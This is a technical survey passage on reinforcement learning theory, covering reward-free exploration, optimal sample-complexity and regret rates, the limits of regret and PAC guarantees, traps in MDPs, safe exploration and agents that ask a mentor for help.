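*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced this setting. For each state and step, its algorithm sets a reward only for being in that state at that step, and an existing learning algorithm finds policies that get there as often as possible. After doing this for every state and step, the agent gathers its data by running policies drawn at random from the whole collection. It can ignore states that no policy has an appreciable chance of reaching, since they hardly affect the value of any policy.

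A more direct method is RF-UCRL, by Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*. For each state, action and step, it computes an upper bound on the error that the agent could make in estimating the value of any policy under any reward function. The recursion is similar to that of UCB-VI but has no reward term:

E_h(s, a) = min { H − h, (H − h) · √(2β/n) + Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′ | s, a) · max_{a′} E_{h+1}(s′, a′) },

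where n is the number of tries at that step and β is a term that grows slowly with n. The agent always takes the action with the largest E_h, and it stops when the largest bound at the start of an episode is at most ε/2.

The policy in a given episode is thus the one that leads to the greatest uncertainty, whatever its reward happens to be. Suppose the agent in world B has to know the corridor's success rate to within 0.05. With the margin used above, this takes 600 tries. The agent loses 300 in terms of the original reward, a hundred times as much as the optimistic agent. This loss may be acceptable in a simulator or a separate test phase.

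Learning for every possible reward also takes more data. Jin and colleagues proved that any such algorithm needs at least of order S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case, a factor of S more than for one reward function given in advance. For a single reward, the agent only needs to estimate one number for each action, the expected value after it, but planning for any reward requires all S transition probabilities. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that RF-UCRL needs at most of order (SAH⁴/ε²)(ln(1/δ) + S) episodes. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists an upper bound of S²AH³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and shows that the extra factor of S disappears when the agent prepares for only a moderate number of reward functions.

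### The best known rates

For finite MDPs and a single reward function, researchers now know almost exactly how much data an algorithm needs in the worst case. Finding an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose optimality gap is at most ε, takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. With S = 100 states, A = 10 actions, H = 20 steps per episode and ε = 1, that is 8 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving ε raises the number to 32 million.

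Domingues, Ménard and colleagues proved in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) that no algorithm can do better in general. In their hard examples, the agent decides how long to wait, then moves through a tree of states to one of many end points and picks an action. Every combination of time, end point and action leads to a rewarding state with probability 1/2, except one, which has a slightly higher probability. Since the reward at stake is proportional to H, a gap of ε corresponds to a difference in probability of about ε/H, and detecting this takes about (H/ε)² tries of each combination. There are about HSA combinations, so the total is about SAH³/ε² tries. If transition probabilities are the same at every step, the timing doesn't matter and H³ becomes H².

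The same examples show that the regret over K episodes must be at least of order √(H³SAK) when K is at least HSA. UCB-VI with the variance-based bonus was the first algorithm to match this lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but only after about S³AH³ episodes, or 80 billion in the example above. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed this minimum with an optimistic algorithm whose regret is of order min{√(SAH³K), HK} for every K. For every ε, the algorithm also finds an ε-optimal policy after a number of episodes of order SAH³/ε². Both bounds hold up to logarithmic factors.

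Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, removed the logarithm from the leading term. In earlier algorithms the bonus contains a fixed logarithmic factor to make sure that the estimates are always optimistic. In theirs, this factor shrinks as the agent collects more data on an action. The estimates can then fall slightly below the true values, and the proof limits how much this costs. The expected regret is at most of order

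√(H³SAK) + H³S²A(ln K)².

The second term dominates until K is very large, so the bound of Zhang and colleagues is better for smaller K. The new algorithm also leads to a method that finds an ε-optimal policy in on the order of SAH³ ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes, which matches the lower bound up to a constant, when ε is small enough and δ is not extremely small. The method runs the algorithm several times, picks one past policy at random from each run, tests the selected policies and returns the best.

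If transition probabilities are the same at every step and the total reward per episode is at most 1, the episode length has little effect on long-run regret. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) gives a regret bound of order √(SAK) plus a fixed term of order S⁸A³, ignoring logarithmic factors in both. It is an open question whether any algorithm can avoid such a large fixed term.

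Progress in the continuing setting has been similar. An earlier 2026 paper by Zamir and colleagues presents an algorithm that achieves the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors, without advance knowledge of how much the starting state can affect total reward under the best policy. If that effect is 10, and there are 10 states and two actions, the algorithm reaches this rate after about 200,000 steps, whereas the guarantee for the previous algorithm of this kind began at about 10⁵⁶ steps.

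## What regret and PAC bounds allow

Researchers usually judge an algorithm by its regret or by the number of episodes it needs to find a good policy. The implications for a single patient or customer depend on the algorithm's sequence of optimality gaps Δ_1, Δ_2, Δ_3, …, one for each episode, and very different sequences can satisfy the same bound.

### Definitions

Two numbers summarise such a sequence. The regret after K episodes is the sum of the first K gaps, R(K) = Δ_1 + … + Δ_K. In an endless run, the mistake count N_ε is the number of episodes whose gap exceeds ε. Both are random because the agent's policies depend on its random observations. Dann and colleagues (2017) use both to define the common guarantees.

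| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected regret | The mean of R(K) is at most F(K) |
| High-probability regret | For each K, R(K) > F(K, δ) with probability at most δ |
| Uniform high-probability regret | R(K) > F(K, δ) for some K with probability at most δ |
| PAC | For one chosen ε, N_ε > F(ε, δ) with probability at most δ |
| Uniform-PAC | N_ε > F(ε, δ) for some ε > 0 with probability at most δ |

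The function F is fixed in advance and may also depend on S, A and H. In the two PAC definitions, it may grow only polynomially with S, A, H, 1/ε and ln(1/δ). A regret bound is informative only if it is sublinear, meaning that F(K)/K tends to zero, because regret cannot exceed HK.

A uniform bound holds for every K at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05, at least 95% of runs stay within the limit at every K, whereas an ordinary high-probability bound can fail in a different 5% of runs for each K.

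In the following examples, the largest possible gap is 1.

### Bad episodes under a small regret

Suppose an algorithm runs the worst policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy in all others. After K episodes it has failed at most √K times, so its regret is at most √K. In general, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than this. Yet the failures continue indefinitely, and the thousandth comes in episode 1,000,000. By then the average gap per episode is at most 0.001, but the patient in that episode still gets the worst available treatment.

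A tighter bound makes the failures rarer but doesn't end them. If regret may grow only like ln K, the algorithm can still fail in episodes 3, 8, 21, 55, 149 and so on, or 13 times in the first million episodes and 20 times in the first billion. Dann and colleagues proved that an algorithm can satisfy any regret bound that grows without limit and still make infinitely many mistakes, by running a bad policy each time the bound has grown enough to allow another.

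Regret also doesn't measure how the loss is spread across episodes. A thousand episodes with a gap of 1 and a million episodes with a gap of 0.001 both add up to 1,000. In drug treatment, the first could mean rare but severe complications and the second frequent minor side effects.

Chen and colleagues write that regret bounds often translate readily into PAC guarantees, by which they mean guarantees for the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, such as a random pick from its past policies. Such a guarantee doesn't limit the number of mistakes made during learning. In the first example, a policy picked at random from the first million is the best policy 99.9% of the time, but the mistake count is still infinite.

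Real algorithms don't schedule failures like this, but UCRL2 and UCB-VI try every action in every state infinitely often if they run forever, because their bonuses contain the logarithm of the number of episodes.

### Unlucky runs

An expected-regret bound averages over runs as well as episodes. Suppose an algorithm has a 0.1% chance of running the worst policy in all K = 1,000,000 episodes, and otherwise always runs an optimal policy. Its expected regret is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, which is again √K. A hospital that runs the algorithm once has a 0.1% chance of using the worst policy on every patient.

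Something similar can happen with well-known bandit algorithms. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) explains that algorithms with optimal expected regret can have a "heavy-tailed risk", meaning that the probability that regret grows in proportion to K falls only polynomially as K increases, rather than exponentially as in a light-tailed algorithm. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) calls expected regret "only a coarse summary of algorithmic behavior" and argues that controlling these tails is a key objective in safety-critical settings.

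A high-probability bound limits the regret in most runs but not in the rest. Suppose an algorithm picks one policy at the start and keeps it for the whole run, picking the worst policy with probability 0.05 and the best one otherwise. It satisfies any high-probability bound with δ = 0.05, but its expected regret is 0.05K.

Researchers can turn a high-probability bound into an expected one by assuming the maximum regret, HK, in the runs where the bound fails. As Zamir and colleagues explain, this adds δHK to the expected regret. The usual remedy is to make δ very small, for example 1/K, so that the added term is at most H. The operator must then know the number of episodes, K, in advance.

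### What a PAC bound leaves open

An algorithm whose gap is 0.05 in every episode makes no mistakes at ε = 0.1, so it satisfies any PAC bound for that ε. But its regret is 50,000 after a million episodes and keeps growing. Many PAC algorithms behave like this because they stop learning once they have found an ε-optimal policy.

A PAC bound also doesn't limit how large the mistakes are or when they happen. In the earlier example of MDPs with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, a PAC bound for ε = 1 must allow about 8 million mistakes, and each could have a gap as large as 20. The bound also doesn't identify the bad episodes, as policy certificates are meant to do.

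A valid PAC guarantee can mean little in practice, as experiments by Dann and colleagues show. They ran several algorithms for 10 million episodes on random MDPs with three actions and ten steps per episode. Even with only five states, three of the PAC algorithms (MoRMax, Delayed Q-learning and UCFH) would not have changed their policy once in that time, because their proofs require so much data before each update. To see any learning, the researchers reduced the required data by a factor of 1,000 for MoRMax and Delayed Q-learning and by a factor of a million for UCFH, which invalidated the guarantees.

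Someone who knows K can choose ε so that a PAC bound also limits regret. Suppose the bound allows 1/ε² mistakes. In the worst case, each mistake has a gap of 1 and each remaining episode has a gap of ε. For a million episodes, this gives the following totals.

| ε | Mistakes allowed | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,090 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 19,900 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

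A large ε allows too much loss in the episodes that don't count as mistakes, and a small ε allows too many mistakes. The best choice is of order K^(−1/3), which gives a regret of order K^(2/3). Dann and colleagues proved that no conversion from a PAC bound of this kind can do better. This rate also holds only for values of K that match the chosen ε. With ε = 0.01, the regret after 100 million episodes could be about a million, because the allowed loss of 0.01 per episode never shrinks.

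### Uniform-PAC and a failure at episode one billion

A uniform-PAC bound rules out a constant gap. If every gap were 0.05, the algorithm would make infinitely many mistakes at ε = 0.04, but the bound allows only finitely many at each ε. The same reasoning shows that the gaps converge to zero with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bound also limits regret. A gap of 0.3 counts as a mistake at every level ε from 0 up to 0.3, so integrating over all levels gives back 0.3. Doing this for all episodes gives the formula in Steier's survey:

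R(K) ≤ ∫₀ᴴ min{K, F(ε, δ)} dε.

The minimum appears because K episodes can't contain more than K mistakes. If the largest gap is 1 and F is 1/ε², the integral equals 2√K − 1. For a million episodes, that is 1,999, about a tenth of the best figure in the table. A uniform-PAC bound of order 1/ε² therefore implies regret of order √K, up to logarithmic factors, and this holds for all K at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

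This guarantee still doesn't limit how bad any particular episode can be. Suppose the algorithm runs the best policy in every episode except episode one billion, in which it runs the worst. Then N_ε is 1 for every ε below 1, which is within a bound of 1/ε². The gaps converge to zero and the total regret is 1.

N_ε only counts mistakes, so reordering the episodes doesn't change it. An algorithm that makes its worst mistakes at the start can therefore satisfy the same bound as one that makes them after years of good performance. Liu and colleagues criticize uniform-PAC for this and propose the uniform last-iterate (ULI) guarantee, which limits the gap in each episode.

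### Two guarantees that exclude each other

Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm satisfies all of these guarantees. Even for bandits with two actions, no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret for all K and a finite PAC bound for small ε.

Suppose a clinic treats each patient once. The standard drug helps 55% of patients. The new drug helps either 50% or 60%, but the clinic doesn't know which. The clinic's algorithm has a PAC bound of N mistakes for ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.05.

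If the new drug helps 50% of patients, giving it is a mistake with a gap of 0.05. The bound then guarantees that, with probability at least 0.95, the clinic gives the new drug to at most N patients, however long it operates.

Now suppose the new drug helps 60%. The clinic could still see the same discouraging results by chance. A failure has probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, so it is 0.8 times as likely as before, and a success is more likely. A sequence of up to N results is therefore at least 0.8^N times as likely as in the first case. So with probability at least 0.95 × 0.8^N, the clinic gives the better drug to at most N patients and the worse drug to everyone else.

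If N is 20, this probability is at least 1.1%. Each further patient then adds at least about 0.00055 to the expected regret, which comes to roughly 550,000 after a billion patients, while √K is only about 32,000. A realistic N would be much larger and the probability much smaller, so the conflict might matter only in extremely long runs. But the probability never reaches zero, so the expected regret eventually grows in proportion to K.

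The clinic must therefore either keep giving some patients a drug that looks worse, less and less often but without end, or stop at some point and accept a small chance of using the wrong drug forever. Sublinear expected regret for all K requires the first policy, and a finite mistake count requires the second.

This also applies to uniform-PAC algorithms, since they have a finite mistake bound for every ε. Liu and colleagues note that these algorithms cannot have sublinear expected regret for all K. The algorithms' regret can still be of order √K with high probability, because the runs in which they settle on the wrong action fall within the failure probability δ.

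### UBEV

The 2017 paper also introduced UBEV ("upper bounding the expected next state value"), the first algorithm with a useful uniform-PAC bound. UBEV is an optimistic algorithm similar to UCB-VI, and it never stops learning.

The main difference is the width of its confidence intervals. If the agent has taken an action n times in a given state at a given step, the width is

φ = √( (2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n ),

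where ln ln n counts as zero for n below e. UBEV adds φ to the estimated reward and (H − h)φ to the estimated value of the next state, and caps both at their largest possible values.

The double logarithm grows very slowly. For a clinic with two states, two drugs, three visits and δ = 0.05, the numerator rises from 11.4 at n = 100 to 13.6 at n = 1,000,000, while the width falls from 0.34 to 0.0037.

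The numerator has to grow slightly with n because the intervals must hold at every sample size. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid for one sample size chosen in advance, but an agent that checks its estimates after every observation has infinitely many chances to find the true value outside the interval. One solution is to give sample size n a share of δ proportional to 1/n², since these shares have a finite sum. The widths are then of order √(ln n / n). UBEV instead uses a version of the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running average strays from its mean, to get widths of order √(ln ln n / n). No interval that holds for all n can shrink at a faster rate.

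Older PAC algorithms can't become uniform-PAC simply by continuing to learn, because their confidence intervals are valid for only a finite number of episodes. UCB-VI's intervals remain valid, but their width depends on the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so they can widen even for an action that the agent no longer takes. The width of UBEV's intervals depends only on how many times the agent has tried the action, so it stays the same until the agent tries the action again.

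A rough calculation shows where the mistake bound comes from. The optimality gap is at most the sum of the bonuses along the policy's path, which is of order H²φ. For this to fall below ε, φ must be about ε/H², which takes of order H⁴/ε² observations. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, and each episode visits H of them, so the agent needs about SAH⁴/ε² episodes. The same intervals serve for every ε, so the bound holds for all ε together. The theorem that Dann and colleagues prove gives a mistake count of order

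(SAH⁴/ε²) · min{1 + εS²A, S},

and a regret of order H²(√(SAK) + S³A²), both up to logarithmic factors. For very small ε, the mistake bound exceeds the lower bound by only a factor of H. For large gaps it is much weaker. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, it allows about 40 million episodes with a gap close to the maximum of 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

In the experiments on random MDPs, UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCB-VI that differed essentially only in the width of its intervals. Newer algorithms have better regret bounds. Zamir and colleagues' bound, for example, is lower by a factor of √H for large K, but their algorithm's bonuses depend on K, so the agent must know the number of episodes in advance.

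Uniform-PAC bounds also exist for problems with too many states to treat individually, where the agent describes each state and action by d numerical features. The first such results, in *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021), cover bandits and MDPs that are linear in these features. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) proves that, when transitions are deterministic, the number of episodes whose gap exceeds ε plus a fixed error term is at most of order d²H⁶/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

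### When total loss is the right measure

One could reasonably object that an operator needs only a small total loss. Regret has an advantage here because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it counts both the reward lost by exploring and the reward lost by acting on poor estimates. An algorithm can't lower its regret by reducing one of these losses if that increases the other by more.

For online advertising, the objection is largely right. A website that shows a million adverts and loses 1,000 clicks has lost the same amount whether the bad choices came early, late or in a single afternoon. Each mistake does little harm, and a click from one visitor makes up for a missed click from another, so a low average gap is a good measure of success.

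In a clinical trial, a good result for one patient doesn't compensate another who was given a bad treatment. Liu and colleagues argue that treatments should keep improving as data accumulate, which neither a regret bound nor a mistake count ensures.

Low regret may give patients a good reason to join the trial if they don't know their place in the sequence. In the square-number example, a patient assigned at random to one of the million episodes faces an expected gap of only 0.001. But low regret doesn't justify giving the patient in episode 1,000,000 the worst treatment, because the clinic already has data from 999 earlier failures.

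Total loss is also a poor guide when a single failure can do great harm. In principle, the designer can give such a failure a large penalty in the reward, and regret then accounts for it correctly, but the bound becomes too weak to be useful. Suppose a delivery vehicle's crash counts as a loss of 1 and a minor delay as a loss of 0.000001. A regret bound of √K over a million trips allows a loss equal to 1,000 crashes. The bound guarantees an average loss per trip no greater than one delay only after 10¹² trips. Steier gives the similar example of a controller for an autonomous vehicle, which has to work reliably from the outset and not just on average over its lifetime.

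## Why an untried policy cannot be guaranteed

A controller that has to work the first time it runs needs a guarantee beforehand. An agent that learns only from its own data usually can't provide one because it lacks the necessary information. A better algorithm or more computing power wouldn't supply that information.

### The argument

1. An agent's data give information only about the state-action pairs it has visited, unless it assumes some connection between pairs.
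2. Two MDPs can therefore agree on every pair visited so far and differ on one that the agent has not visited.
3. Until the agent visits that pair, its data follow the same distribution in both MDPs, so it chooses its policies in the same way in both.
4. If the two MDPs have different best policies, an agent that is to do well in both has to visit the pair at some point.
5. In one of the MDPs, the policy that makes this visit is a poor one. A bound issued beforehand has to hold in both, so it can promise no more than the worse MDP allows.

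In the road-and-corridor example, the agent knows that the road is worth 0.6, but not whether the corridor succeeds with probability 0.9 (world A) or 0.1 (world B). Suppose an operator wants a lower bound on the corridor's value that is correct with probability at least 95% in either world. Before the first try, the agent's data follow the same distribution in both worlds, and so does any bound computed from them. To be correct in world B, the bound must be at most 0.1 in at least 95% of runs. The same is then true in world A, although the corridor is worth 0.9 there. If the success probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the bound would have to be 0, which is a valid lower bound for every policy.

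Choosing at random doesn't solve this. If the agent enters the corridor with probability p, its optimality gap is 0.3(1 − p) in world A and 0.5p in world B. Setting p = 0.375 gives a gap of 0.1875 in both worlds, and any other first policy has a larger gap in one of them.

An agent that insists on a guarantee ends up like the greedy agent, which always takes the road.

A policy without a guarantee can still be good. In world A, the corridor is the best policy from the first try, even though nobody could have guaranteed that beforehand. An operator who has seen hundreds of new policies turn out well may also reasonably expect the next one to do so, but this assumes that the next policy resembles the earlier ones.

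### How many visits are enough

Suppose the agent visits the end of the corridor n times and then decides which world it is in. Let α be the probability of a wrong decision in world A and β the probability of a wrong decision in world B. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a standard result in statistics,

α + β ≥ ½ · exp(−n · KL).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one visit helps distinguish the two worlds. If an outcome x has probability p(x) in world A and q(x) in world B, then KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

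To prove this, let P and Q be the probabilities of a complete record of n visits in the two worlds. Any decision the agent makes after seeing a record is wrong in one of the worlds, so α + β is at least Σ min(P, Q). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ√(PQ))² is at most Σ min(P, Q) · Σ max(P, Q), and the second sum is at most 2. By Jensen's inequality, (Σ√(PQ))² is also at least exp(−n · KL). Together, these bounds give α + β ≥ ½ exp(−n · KL). If the agent chooses the number of visits as it learns, the expected number of visits in world A replaces n.

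For the corridor, KL is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. The two error probabilities therefore add up to at least 0.086 after one try and 0.015 after two, so the agent needs at least two tries to bring the sum below 0.02. But with a fixed number of tries, the best rule is to follow the majority of outcomes, and this takes five tries to get below 0.02.

Smaller differences take much longer to detect, because KL shrinks with the square of the difference. If the corridor pays off with probability 0.65 or 0.55, so that the wrong choice has a gap of 0.05, the agent needs at least 157 tries. If the probabilities are 0.605 and 0.595, the gap is 0.005 and the agent needs about 15,500. In general, the number of tries grows in proportion to 1/ε², so a gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many.

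Domingues and colleagues base their worst-case examples on this scaling. Jaksch and colleagues use a similar example for the continuing setting, in which distinguishing a small transition probability p from p + ε takes on the order of p/ε² tries.

### Information from other sources

A policy can be new even when there is already data on each of its parts. Suppose the clinic has given many patients the standard drug at every visit and many others the new drug at every visit, but has never switched a patient between them. It now considers giving the new drug at the first visit and the standard one afterwards. The clinic already has good estimates of every probability that matters, so it can calculate the value of this policy, 0.3 × 1.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.92, before treating anyone this way. With three visits there are 64 deterministic policies, and data on four combinations of state and drug are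 enough to evaluate all of them. The argument that an untried policy cannot be guaranteed therefore applies only to policies that are likely to reach combinations that have not been tried.

Some environments have a structure that lets the agent learn about state-action pairs it has not visited. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) assumes that safety varies smoothly from one state to the next. The agent starts from states and actions known to be safe and uses its measurements there to judge whether nearby states are safe too. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (Moulin and Neu, 2023) studies MDPs in which each transition probability is a weighted sum of known functions. The weights are unknown but the same everywhere, so visiting one pair can reduce the uncertainty about many others. These guarantees depend on the assumed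 structure, and if an unvisited part of the environment doesn't follow it, the agent can be confident in a wrong prediction.

Logged data help if they cover the relevant state-action pairs. With 500 logged trips through the corridor, the agent can estimate its success rate there to within about 0.06 at 95% confidence. A log of a million trips on the road contains no information about the corridor. Garcelon and colleagues point out that methods based on logs often require the old policy to have explored a good deal.

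A simulator lets the agent try state-action pairs without real consequences, but it has to be accurate for the pairs that nobody has tried in reality. If its designers wrongly believe that the real world is world A, the agent will learn in simulation that the corridor is excellent.

A prior also allows a probabilistic guarantee. If it gives world A a probability of 99%, the agent can state before the first try that the corridor is worth 0.9 with probability 99%. This is correct on average over worlds drawn from the prior, but in world B it is wrong every time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, write that this approach requires a prior that includes the true world or something close to it, and an agent that can update its beliefs in a reasonable time. A finite list of possible worlds meets both requirements, but they consider such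 a list unrealistic for many applications.

### When a mistake is permanent

In the corridor, a failed try loses the agent 0.5 in reward, and the agent can use what it learned in the next episode. In other environments, it gets only one try. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell in advance which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, any agent loses, in expectation, at least half of the achievable reward in one of the two possible worlds. Either action reveals which world the agent is in, but the agent cannot then undo its choice.

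A trap is a state or set of states from which good performance is no longer possible. The table compares the usual assumptions that exclude traps with the general case. Its examples are versions of the clinic in which one patient receives treatment indefinitely.

| Class | Condition | Version of the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy eventually reaches every state | The clinic always gives one of the two drugs |
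| Communicating | Some policy leads from any state to any other | The clinic may also withhold treatment, and an untreated unstable patient never recovers |
| Weakly communicating | The same, except for states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does | The patient also starts in a "newly diagnosed" state |
| Multichain | No restriction, so traps are possible | A third drug can cause permanent damage |

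In a communicating MDP with diameter D, a mistake loses the agent at most about D in reward, because the agent can get from any state to a better one in at most D steps on average and misses a reward of at most 1 per step on the way. Jaksch and colleagues prove that the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most of order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can have a worst-case regret below order √(DSAT).

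Regret can never exceed T, so the bound for UCRL2 is informative only when T is larger than about D²S²A, ignoring constants and logarithms. For two states and two actions, this threshold is 800 steps if D is 10 and 8 million if D is 1,000. If there is a reachable trap, D is infinite and the bound gives no information, however long the agent runs.

The algorithm still runs in such an environment, and its optimism makes it try unfamiliar actions, including the one that leads into the trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that agents designed for low regret in environments without traps are well known to fall into traps where they exist.

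Even without a trap, recovery can depend on the policy. Garcelon and colleagues therefore also use a "worst-case" diameter, the longest expected time that any policy takes to get from one state to another. In the clinic that may withhold treatment, the ordinary diameter is 10, but the worst-case diameter is infinite because a patient who is never treated never recovers. They also warn that an action that is safe in itself can still lead to a region where the agent can no longer meet its performance requirement.

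The episodic setting also assumes recovery, because it resets the state at the start of each episode. This is reasonable if each episode is a new patient, but not if each is a flight by the same helicopter, because a crash in one flight also ruins the next.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) relaxes the usual assumption for a different reason, which is that designers often list states the agent can never reach, such as physically impossible combinations of position and speed. An algorithm like UCRL2 assumes that these unseen states are highly rewarding and may keep trying to reach them, so its regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps, T. The paper's algorithm, TUCRL, stops considering a transition to an unseen state once it has tried the action often enough without seeing that transition. With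 ten states, ten actions and a million steps, that takes about 100 tries. But the theorem requires that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out reachable traps.

### Measures that ignore the trap

Some definitions of regret make an agent in a trap look successful. In the discounted setting, a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ as much as one now, for some γ below 1. One common measure of regret adds up, over all steps, the difference between the best possible value from the agent's current state and the value of its policy there. Moulin and Neu show how this measure can miss the harm done by a trap. If γ is 0.99 and the best policy earns 1 per step, walking straight into a trap that gives no rewards adds 1/(1 − γ) = 100 to the regret. No policy can earn anything from inside the trap, so the agent's policy is then as good as the best one,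 and the regret stays at 100 even though the agent misses a total reward of a million over a million steps.

Jaksch and colleagues avoid this by comparing the agent with the best policy on the path that policy would follow. Moulin and Neu also measure each policy from the starting distribution, and assume the agent can reset itself at any time. Without resets, an agent may pass through the important states only once, which is not enough to learn a good policy for them.

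Cohen and colleagues study a criterion called asymptotic optimality. An agent meets the strong version if, in every computable environment, the difference between the best possible value from its current position and the value of its own policy tends to zero with probability 1. This requirement is weak because it ignores all past damage. Yet they prove that any agent that meets it will eventually be "destroyed" or "incapacitated", unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever.

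The proof uses a pair of worlds that the agent can't tell apart. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a few times and then avoids it for good. Some computable world matches the true one so far, but in that world one more try would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must be near-optimal in every computable world can't ignore this possibility, so it repeats every course of action infinitely often as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7%, and it falls to zero as the tries continue. The agent avoids destruction only if it loses the ability to take such actions, which is what "incapacitated" means here.

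A Bayesian agent can avoid this outcome because it stops exploring once it expects to lose more than it gains from another try. It may therefore miss a better action, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a dangerous world.

### Keeping a way back

An agent can also limit its exploration to states from which it expects it can return. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines a policy as safe at level 0.98 if, when the operator recalls the agent at a random time, a return policy would bring it home with probability at least 0.98 under the agent's current beliefs.

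The same return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose the way home is to the left in one environment and upwards in another, and the agent can't tell which one it is in. A way back exists in both, but the agent doesn't know which to take. Marking individual states as safe isn't enough, because the danger can depend on how often the agent visits a state.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Every policy that meets this condition is safe, but it may exclude some safe policies.

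The method was tested on a simulated Mars rover, with real elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area. The rover can drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it can enter craters that it can't leave. The table shows how much each explorer reduced the uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
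| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The unrestricted explorer learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so caution improved exploration here. However, the strictest of the three levels of caution allowed much less exploration than the loosest, and a level of 1.0 was impossible.

The rover can judge ground it has never driven on because it has satellite measurements and can estimate heights from a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that safe exploration depends on learning about states before visiting them. The probabilities are also only as accurate as the rover's beliefs about the terrain. The rover replans after every step, and each plan includes a return only to the position where that plan starts, so small risks can add up over a long run.

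### Asking for help

The agent can learn where a trap is from someone who already knows. In "Heaven or Hell", one question to a reliable mentor is enough. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that, in the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

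Plaut and colleagues (2024) study how often an agent needs help to avoid catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never sees how dangerous its actions were. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so even tiny risks matter over a long run.

Asking a mentor occasional questions is provably not enough, in general, to avoid catastrophe. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, with the range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and the safe action varies independently between sections. An agent that has asked only 100 questions has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding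 catastrophe is about four in a million, although the mentor would avoid it with certainty. For any algorithm whose share of steps with questions tends to zero, there are provably cases in which catastrophe becomes almost certain as the run gets longer.

The outlook improves if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary prediction task. The agent also needs "local generalization": an action that the mentor chose in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. The algorithm in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues then works as follows:

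1. A standard learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers.
2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action.
3. If that situation is similar enough, the agent takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor shows.

The agent also asks the mentor at random times to improve its predictions. It can still make mistakes, but only by taking an action that the mentor chose in a similar situation, which limits the added risk. As the run gets longer, the agent makes the similarity requirement stricter, and both the total added risk and the share of steps on which it asks tend to zero.

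The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. The agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor tends to zero, as does the rate at which it asks the mentor for help, even though the environment never resets.

These guarantees can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, the bound reaches 1% after 100 million steps for n = 1 and after 10⁴⁴ steps for n = 10. These are worst-case figures, and an agent that meets few unfamiliar situations may need far less help.

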